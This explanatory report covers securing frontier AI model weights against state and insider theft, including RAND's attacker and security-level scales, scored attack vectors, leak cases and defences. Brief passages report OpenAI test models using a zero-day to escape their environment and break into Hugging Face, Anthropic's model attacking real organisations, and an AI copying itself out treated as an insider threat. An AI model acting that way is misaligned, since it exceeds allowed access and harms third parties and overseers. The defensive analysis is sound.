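# Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights from State Theft, and Whether Security Commitments Hold

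## What are model weights, and why would a state steal them?

A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's predictions and answers are good. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, generally keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. Customers send questions to the developer's machines, which run the model and send back only the answers.

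Several developers have promised to guard their model weights and to strengthen that protection as the models become more dangerous. The hardest opponent is a state with professional intelligence services, which can bribe people, break in, or wait for an opportunity. How much protection is worth paying for depends first on what a state would gain from stealing the weights.

### What a thief would gain

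RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, including government security staff and people at AI companies. It argues on economic grounds for protecting the weights first, because a rival who copies them gets the result of all the developer's work at once. To reproduce the model from scratch, the rival would need thousands of specialised processors, the training data and all the improvements in method that went into the original. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

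A thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and the computing power to run the model. Many engineers know the architecture, and its description is short enough for any of them to memorize. RAND thinks a thief might even infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures describe models that newer ones have long since overtaken, but they give an idea of how little it costs to run a stolen model compared with training one.

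*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government would cope with AI-related threats, repeats RAND's caution that stolen weights give cheap use of the full model only in some cases. A state can cheaply run a model for one team of analysts, but running it for a whole economy takes data centres full of chips, which it cannot steal over a network. The thief also gets only the model as it stood on the day of the theft, not the data and know-how needed to train its successor.

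A state may care less about the saving than about the privacy. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can watch for abuse and close accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted a group whose methods matched those of a Russia-based hacking outfit (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The group had allegedly used AI at nearly every stage of its operations against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. If it had run its own copy of the weights, no provider would have been monitoring its use.

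The model's own refusals would not stop a thief for long either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the results of that training are stored in the weights, so someone who has the weights can undo it with further training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes several ways of doing this. It adds that a thief lacks the legal, commercial and reputational reasons a company has to be careful.

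A state may also steal weights to catch up with a rival. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a successful theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to five American AI companies at the end of September 2026 that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead at a click, according to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation. "Years" may be an overestimate. Bengio and colleagues put the best secret models less than one year ahead of the best freely available ones on prominent benchmarks, so on that measure a thief would gain months. Months could still matter a good deal if the newest model can do something dangerous that older ones cannot.

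### Theft, distillation and open release

A rival can get some of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model, typically by sending that model huge numbers of questions and collecting the answers. Anthropic alleges that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba did this between May and July 2026. It counted more than 151 million exchanges, peaking at nearly three million a day, from over 3,500 accounts that it called fraudulent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

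The distiller ends up with an imitation, whose new weights it trained at its own expense, and the original file never leaves the developer's machines. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists copying through queries as a separate problem from the theft of weights. Developers fight distillation by monitoring their customers, and theft by monitoring their computers, buildings and staff. A company could prevent any theft of its weights and still lose a good part of its advantage to distillers, which is one reason to be wary of claims that weight security alone would preserve a national lead.

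In an open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights for anyone to download. Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done so, and OpenAI did it with two models in August 2025. This lets researchers study the model, small companies adapt it, and users run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. The House Homeland Security Committee also sees Chinese open releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. Nobody can take a release back, because copies remain wherever people have stored them.

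RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Weight security therefore concerns only the models that a developer has decided to hold back. A theft overrides that decision and is as irreversible as a release, but it happens without the precautions that a careful developer takes before publishing, such as testing how the model behaves after someone has stripped out its safeguards. The developer may also not know about the theft.

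### Some terms from computer security

*Exfiltration* means copying data out of a protected system without permission. The original stays where it was, so the victim has no missing file to notice. However, the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent.

An *insider* is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the maker has not yet identified or fixed, so even a fully updated system is vulnerable. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test combined a zero-day with other flaws, got out of their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. According to the CyberWire, the models obtained data about evaluations. Someone trying to steal weights could use the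 same method, although weights were not the target in this case.

A system's *supply chain* is everything external that it depends on, such as chips, software, cloud companies and contractors. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, was breached through its supply chain in October 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines and used it to get into those machines.

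An *isolated network* has no connection to the internet. Keeping a file on one is an obvious way to protect it, but this is awkward for a business whose customers expect to reach the model online at any hour. Isolation can also fail by mistake. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic ran 141,006 cybersecurity tests in a setting that should have had no internet access, but an error left the internet reachable. In a handful of cases, Anthropic's model then attacked real organisations, which it mistook for part of the test.

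### The public record of leaks and thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. A year and a half earlier, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and about a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The two statements are consistent only if a leak does not count as a theft. That distinction matters little for judging how well companies can secure their weights, because in both cases the weights ended up somewhere the developer had not put them.

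In the best-known break-in at a frontier developer, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023 and took details about the design of its technology from employees' conversations, according to SC Media's *OpenAI breach in 2023 raises national security concerns* (2024), which draws on a New York Times report of July 2024. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish account of the same report, adds that the messaging system was an employee forum separate from the company's other systems, and that the intruder gained no passwords to those systems. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that no customer data had been taken and the hacker seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, argued that the company's security left it open to worse intrusions by states.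 The company later dismissed him for leaking information and denies that his criticism was a factor.

Only one criminal case has gone through a full trial, that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Justice Department's press release on the January 2026 verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During the same period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. In December 2023, shortly before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that binds thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The press release does not mention model weights.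 The material would help someone build a supercomputer to train a model, which a thief of trained weights would not need.

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, and an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes. In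 October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The case therefore proves that an insider took AI secrets while building a business in China, but not that the theft was a state operation.

Later news has changed this picture only a little. In a story on the Khanna letters, Alper reports that few thefts of weights have come to light, which is vaguer than "none". The closest thing to a new case is the hack of Fireworks. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists partly built AI models among the data the attackers accessed. Fireworks runs models for other companies, so these were probably customers' unfinished projects and not the weights of a frontier model.

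### Why silence is weak evidence

The public learns of a theft only if someone detects it and someone discloses it. OpenAI noticed its intruder but kept quiet for more than a year, until two anonymous sources spoke to a newspaper. Twenty-two months passed between Ding's first uploads and his indictment. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations as early as April 2026, but the company found out in July, when OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face prompted it to check. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole customers' prompts at three AI hosting companies for months before researchers caught it.

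Little of this took the skill of an intelligence service. The judge in Ding's case found his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for about a year. A competent service can do much better, and it has good reason to stay hidden for years, because it can reuse an undiscovered way in to steal the next model. The public also never learns some of what governments know about such operations. RAND's list of ways to attack an AI company includes a few advanced methods because several experts said states had used them, although there was no public evidence of this.

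The silence is still some evidence that the weights have not been stolen. If Chinese companies had held the weights of the leading American models, they would have had less reason to send 151 million queries through fraudulent accounts. This suggests that widespread theft has not already happened. It is weaker evidence against a single theft by an intelligence service, which might keep the weights for its own hackers and not share them with any company.

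### What a security commitment is

A security commitment is a developer's public promise to protect the weights of certain models to a certain standard. It usually appears in a frontier safety policy, a published document that sets out which safeguards the company will apply as models reach particular capabilities. The standard may name the attackers that the protection should stop, as RAND's scale of five security levels does. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* summarises a Financial Times story that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third level in December 2026. Reuters could not verify the story.

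Such a promise does little good if the company keeps it only for a while. If a developer guards a model's weights well for two years but relaxes for a month and someone copies them, it has only delayed the theft, and no later effort can bring the copy back. Old models become less valuable to a thief as freely available ones catch up, but each new model gives thieves a more valuable target. The strongest protections also have to be started early. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years, so a company that drops the work when money is short cannot have it ready when a dangerous model arrives. Outsiders would have trouble telling that security had slipped, so a government could go on relying on the promise long after the company had stopped keeping it.

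## How are attackers and levels of protection graded?

A promise to protect weights against "sophisticated attackers" is vague because it doesn't specify who the attackers are or how hard they will try. A common scale comes from the RAND report mentioned above, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). It has five grades of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five grades of protection, called security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system is at a given security level if it can probably stop attackers of the same-numbered grade.

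Fixed levels like these have gone somewhat out of fashion in computer security. General guides, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST (the US government's standards institute), now tend to let each organisation define its own requirements. RAND objects that organisations then reach very different conclusions about what counts as secure. This is tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but less so when a theft could harm others.

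### How RAND built the scale

The scale rests mainly on the interviews with RAND's 32 experts. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Another 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and the last four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31, but the itemised groups add up to 32.)

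RAND defined the five grades of attacker and listed the ways of getting at the weights. It then asked the experts how likely each grade was to succeed with each method, and used their estimates to sort protective measures into levels. The table gives the definitions of the grades, which RAND reprinted unchanged in 2026.

| Grade | Attacker (operational capacity) | Protection (security level) |
|---|---|---|
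| 1 | **OC1, amateur attempts.** One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access. Example: hobbyist hackers. | **SL1.** Can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| 2 | **OC2, professional opportunistic efforts.** One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal hacking infrastructure, no existing access. Example: individual professional hackers. | **SL2.** Can likely stop most professional efforts that are untargeted or take moderate effort. |
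| 3 | **OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders.** Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major infrastructure, no existing access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access. Examples: famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees. | **SL3.** Can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. |
| 4 | **OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.** A hundred people from various professions, a year, up to $10 million, vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications. Example: many intelligence agencies. | **SL4.** Can likely stop most standard operations by such institutions. |
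| 5 | **OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.** A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure and access built up over decades. Example: the few operations that the most capable states care about most. | **SL5.** One could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations. |

The grades describe individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. A leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but it runs only a handful at OC5. The grade a developer will face from such a state depends on how badly the state wants the developer's weights. Likewise, a capable group of hackers counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target. Budgets rise unevenly between grades, increasing tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold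 to OC5.

OC3 is an odd category because it includes both a gang of ten with no access and a single employee with a great deal of it. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. As a result, SL2 doesn't account for insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google DeepMind has since created its own "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the company's policy of April 2026. Those are roughly the attackers in OC3, so the company may have found the full step to SL3 too large to take at once.

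### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

An attack vector is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as stealing a password or bribing an employee. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories. It included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts said it had been used in secret.

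The experts then helped score each vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table gives one example from each category, with scores from Nevo and colleagues.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
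| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking employees ("social engineering") | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Backdoors planted in algorithms or products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
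| AI-specific attacks (5) | Finding flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching into an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising services or equipment the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

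Some attacks need little skill. An amateur has about an even chance of tricking an employee, and a criminal syndicate does as well at bribery as a standard state operation. But a standard state operation has only a 20% to 40% chance of getting into an isolated network, compared with 60% to 80% for a top-priority operation.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so these numbers are not the chance that someone steals the weights. It also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the attack was meant to beat. The scores also depend on whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, so a state that could easily send armed men into a data centre may still get a low score for doing so.

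The scores also date from 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors (all five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password cracking) as liable to change very fast. They did not mark the use of zero-days, yet OpenAI's models used one when they broke into Hugging Face. If amateurs get access to such models without safeguards, their score of 1 for zero-days will be too low. The definitions of the attackers would need less revision than the scores, because they compare an operation's capability with that of a certain number of skilled people. For example, an amateur whose AI does the work of ten professionals would belong in OC3.

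### From scores to security levels

The scores roughly determine each defence's security level. A defence against an attack vector goes into the level with the same number as the least capable attacker who scores above 1 on that vector. Social engineering already scores 3 for amateurs, so the defence starts at SL1, which includes multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, and an insider threat programme first appears in SL3. An armed break-in first scores above 1 at OC4, and SL4 adds guards. RAND also adjusted the levels over several rounds with the experts, partly so that the failure of one defence would not leave the weights exposed.

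The rule also shows which defences a company needs only against states. RAND says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The score table actually has nine such rows:

- planting a candidate for a job
- using leverage over the organisation
- getting past physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover
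- reading signals that a machine gives off unintentionally
- planting backdoors in algorithms or products
- extracting the model

The count is eight without military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. Either way, most of these attacks go through people, buildings or hardware, so a company that has spent all its effort on keeping criminals out of its software would have little protection against them.

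"Infeasible" here means that an attack has up to a 20% chance of success. At 20%, an attacker who can try again has a reasonable chance of eventually getting past the defence.

### What happens when attackers try again

The scores describe a single operation, and RAND warns that many attempts make it more likely that one succeeds. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* operations are independent of each other, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

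1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system stops 95% of a certain kind of operation, the chance that at least one of ten such operations succeeds is about 40%, since 0.95^10 is about 0.60. If the system stops only 80%, the chance rises to 89%. To keep the risk over ten operations below 10%, the system would have to stop about 99% of such operations.

The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 call for stopping "most" operations but don't specify a percentage. A system that stops four in five would fit the wording of SL4. But a leading state can run more than a hundred operations of this grade a year, and several states may be interested, so a state could well steal the weights from such a system even if the developer has done everything right.

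The formula probably overstates the danger, because real operations against one company are not independent. Suppose a 20% chance of success means that one company in five has a security hole that every attacker finds, while the other four have none. The chance that at least one of ten attempts on a company succeeds would then be 20%, the same as for a single attempt. The true probability should lie between 20% and the formula's 89%. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, but it may also teach the attackers what to try next.

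A theft also usually takes several steps, which helps the defender. If the steps are independent, an attacker with an 80% chance at each of three necessary steps completes all three only about half the time. For both reasons, putting the scores into the formula does not give the probability that a particular developer will lose its weights.

### A level is an outcome, a benchmark is a list

A system meets a security level if it stops a certain grade of attacker. To help developers reach each level, RAND provides a benchmark, a list of the concrete measures it estimates to be the minimum needed. The lists are cumulative, so the one for SL4 includes everything from SL1 to SL3.

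A developer might reach the intended level of protection through measures that are not on the list, or adopt every listed measure and still lose its weights because someone configured a server wrongly. RAND therefore calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its press release describes them as guidelines. RAND suggests using them to spot a company whose protection consistently falls short of what experts expect, which makes them more useful as a warning than as proof of security.

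*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a footnote in which Google DeepMind aligns its security levels with RAND's goals and principles, but not with RAND's specific measures. This leaves the company free to choose better measures as technology changes, but it also makes the commitment harder to check. Instead of confirming that the company has installed the measures on a list, an auditor would have to imitate an intelligence service's attack to find out whether the company's system would stop it.

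The same level can also have more than one list of measures. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, works with security staff from AI companies and government on protection against the most capable states. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), keeps RAND's definition of SL5 but lists its own measures, written as additions to a general NIST catalogue of security controls. A developer that claims to meet SL5 would have to say whether it means the definition, RAND's list or the Task Force's.

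It would also have to specify which system it refers to. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service that customers use over the internet, and copies that run on another organisation's machines. A thief needs only one copy, so if four of these settings are at SL3 and the fifth is at SL1, the thief will try the fifth. The same applies to different kinds of attack, since extra spending on software security does not make up for weak physical security.

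### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Some would have made SL3 slightly stricter and others slightly looser. RAND found more basic disagreement about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, experts thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough to stop any attacker. At the other, they claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, the measures that SL4 and SL5 add are a waste of money. If the second is right, the measures in SL5 cannot achieve their purpose, though those in SL4 might still stop lesser operations.

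The experts mostly agreed about what criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. They also gave similar answers about ordinary hacking but very different ones about physical break-ins, supply chain attacks and human intelligence operations. The level of protection against states therefore depends most on the scores the experts agreed on least.

RAND reduced the experts' answers to a rough "center of mass", so the scores hide some of their disagreement. A 3 might mean that everyone thought the odds were about even, or that some thought the attack nearly impossible and others nearly certain. Most experts also commented on only a minority of the vectors, so a score for a state operation may rest on a few people's judgement.

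Such a dispute is hard to settle from public evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND gives this as one reason its scores may be too low. It adds that states probably have methods nobody else knows about, and that an attack costs them little once they have built the tools.

RAND's procedure may have partly offset this. RAND disregarded an expert's score if existing evidence directly contradicted it, for example if the expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had repeatedly carried it out. This filter would tend to push scores up, because a known attack can prove that a score is too low, while almost no evidence can prove that a secret service is incapable of an attack.

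Professional background seems to explain part of the split. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applied the same scale to the protection of technical know-how and reported a similar disagreement. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals, was necessary or worth its cost. Experts from the intelligence community mostly thought it was essential. They have presumably seen more of what states do, but they may also be used to budgets and working habits that would not work for a company.

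The other main dispute among RAND's experts was over measures that would slow down work. Some thought that weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unfeasible. They were just as divided about output-rate limits, which cap how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. Some considered these limits incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it.

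Nobody seems to have disputed that sound basic infrastructure is important or that insiders are a danger. The experts also overwhelmingly agreed that a promising next step was confidential computing, which means processing data inside hardware that keeps it encrypted and unreadable to the rest of the machine. In mid-2024, it was not yet ready for everyday use.

### What the scale leaves out

RAND's levels cover only the theft or copying of weights. They exclude sabotage that stops a model from running, misuse by customers with ordinary access, and tampering such as secretly altering a model. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret. It notes that developers would find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil.

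Later work aims to prevent more than theft. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that would also protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues extend protection to research software and the data that goes into and comes out of a model. They treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the system as a kind of insider. Their draft has no measures specifically against such a model, but they expect the defences against states to help.

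The largest omission is what RAND calls algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method could improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

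Insights are also harder to guard. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but an insight may be in code, in documents and in the memories of many employees, and some insights can be explained in a short conversation. An output-rate limit that would delay the theft of terabytes of weights for years would not stop someone from sending out a page of notes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five grades of attacker. They count 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are specific to insights, including getting an employee to reveal secrets in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning secrets from former staff. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, this is an informal habit of telling people only what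 they need to know. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is difficult for researchers whose job is to combine ideas.

These levels are based on less evidence than those for the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and list only one of them under AI research, so the group may have had little first-hand knowledge of how such restrictions would affect a research team.

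An organisation can choose a different level for each kind of secret, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The insight levels supplement the protection of the weights rather than replace it, partly because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Even SL5 protection on the servers that held OpenAI's weights would not have stopped the hacker who got into its employee forum in 2023.

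## How can weights be protected from criminals and insiders?

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer wants to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples to improve it at a particular task. The simplest way is to give her access to the weights file. She copies the weights to her team's server, trains the model and saves the new version next to the old one. When the project ends, she forgets about both versions.

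An insider with access to the weights could easily copy them to a disk and sell them. Criminals who tricked her into revealing her password could do the same, because her account would give them the same access. Even if they failed to get her password, they might later find forgotten copies of the weights.

SL3 covers criminal gangs and insiders together partly because, as RAND points out, measures that reduce the risk from employees also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. Other measures help mainly against one group, as background checks do against insiders and prompt software updates do against hackers, so RAND included in SL3 everything it thought necessary against either.

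One recommendation is for developers to assume that an attacker has some unexpected access or ability, perhaps because he works for the developer or has studied the system for longer than the people who built it. The main response is to shrink the attack surface, meaning all the points where someone could try to get in or get data out.

### Copies, machines and keys

A thief will look for the least protected copy. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks copies on its network. At SL3, it also limits the weights to a few centrally managed places. Anyone who needs another full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

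These rules would have prevented the researcher's forgotten copies, but they don't help with a copy that nobody has listed, such as an old backup. RAND cites a 2023 report that Microsoft's AI researchers had made a mistake of this kind, accidentally exposing 38 terabytes of confidential data, which is more than a frontier model takes up.

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on the same computer, so a flaw in the software that separates them could expose one customer's data to another. At SL3, the machines that hold weights or encryption keys run neither other organisations' programs nor less secure ones. Anyone coming from a public area has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach them. Staff search the premises for intruders about once an hour. They also search for unauthorised devices about once a month, because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker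 full remote control of a computer. Attackers may still get in through a dedicated machine's administrators or the company that hosts it, as they did at Fireworks.

The developer also encrypts the stored weights and keeps the keys in a separate management system that requires authentication. Someone who steals a disk without the key cannot read the weights. But ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so they are readable in the machine's memory while it runs. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap.

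An attacker may also target the credentials that unlock the keys. Hackers who broke into LastPass, a company that stores passwords, started by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. SL3 requires critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on production systems, and it allows only devices that comply with security policy onto the company's network.

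### How to use weights without reading them

These measures don't stop a researcher from stealing the weights, because she needs to use them for her job. SL3 therefore prohibits even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. They must use a restricted interface, a program that performs certain operations on the weights without revealing them.

Fine-tuning normally has three steps. The model processes an example, a *loss function* measures how wrong its output is, and the training program works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight. RAND suggests splitting these steps between the researcher's computer and the server that holds the weights. Let *x* be the researcher's input, *W* the weights, *h* the output of the model's final layer and *L* the loss.

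1. She sends *x*, and the server runs the model and returns *h*.
2. On her own computer, she calculates *L* and its gradient ∂*L*/∂*h*, which shows how the loss would change if each number in *h* changed slightly. She sends this gradient to the server.
3. The server calculates ∂*L*/∂*W* and can use it to adjust the weights, replacing *W* with *W* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*W*, where *η* is the size of the step. It returns only ∂*L*/∂*x*, the gradient for her input.

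She gets a fine-tuned model without having the weights file. The new version stays on the server, so no second copy is left elsewhere and forgotten.

The security team has to check such an interface for less obvious leaks. If a function returns one weight at a time, a short program could call it billions of times and rebuild the whole file. RAND also warns against an interface that accepts any loss function and returns the result, because an engineer could define the "loss" as the value of the first weight, then of the second, and so on. Even ordinary outputs carry some information about the weights, and RAND cites a 2024 paper that used them to steal part of a commercial model. The team may therefore need to recheck an interface it has certified as safe when someone publishes a new attack.

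The interface also limits what she can study. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives users full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet RAND's requirements. For such work, RAND proposes either a server that lets researchers run any code but limits the rate of output, or a computer without network connections in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. The isolated room is the most flexible option but costs more and is harder to provide for many people.

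### Approval by a second person

If the researcher needs a function that the interface doesn't offer, she can write it, but at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. This prevents a single dishonest employee, or a gang with one stolen account, from quietly adding a function that leaks the weights.

The rule works only if the second person reviews the code carefully. A busy employee may approve code without reading it, especially when it comes from a colleague of many years. RAND also insists that nobody should be able to bypass the approval system, for example with a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. Attackers who control two employees' devices could still propose a change and approve it overnight. To counter this, RAND recommends a waiting period of at least 24 hours, starting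 at SL4.

The restricted interface and the second approval make it much harder for the researcher to leave with the weights, but she can still misuse the model where it is. For example, she could fine-tune it to answer dangerous questions and take the answers home.

### Logs, alarms and decoys

The developer records every sensitive interaction in a log that people can add to but not edit. At SL3, software also looks for unusual activity, such as a surge in outgoing data, very long connections or outputs that aren't readable text, and staff review a sample of the interactions. The software adds up what each user does over many sessions, so splitting a theft into small pieces doesn't necessarily hide it. It also adds up activity across users, in case one attacker is using many accounts.

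A patient thief may still keep their activity looking normal, and an alert can't stop a theft if nobody reads it until the file is gone. Ding uploaded confidential files from Google's network for about a year. An attacker who gets deep enough into the system might also alter the logs, since hardware-level protection for logs starts only at SL4.

RAND also includes honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server. No employee has access to the fake file, so opening it triggers an alert. Many experts told RAND that honeypots don't work. Honeypots seem more promising against an outsider exploring the network than against an employee who already knows where the real weights are.

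### Insider-threat programmes

An insider-threat programme is meant to spot or deter dishonest employees before they steal anything. In RAND's version, the company checks the background of everyone it hires and screens people with access to weights or sensitive systems every six months. It tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute tampering, and it teaches them to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

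RAND supports the last measure by citing a US Defense Department finding that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting it might have stopped some of these thefts earlier. But most cases apparently had no such warning, and the figure excludes everyone who was never caught. Many honest employees also have money troubles or quarrel with their managers, so a company that investigates every sign of trouble will mostly investigate innocent people.

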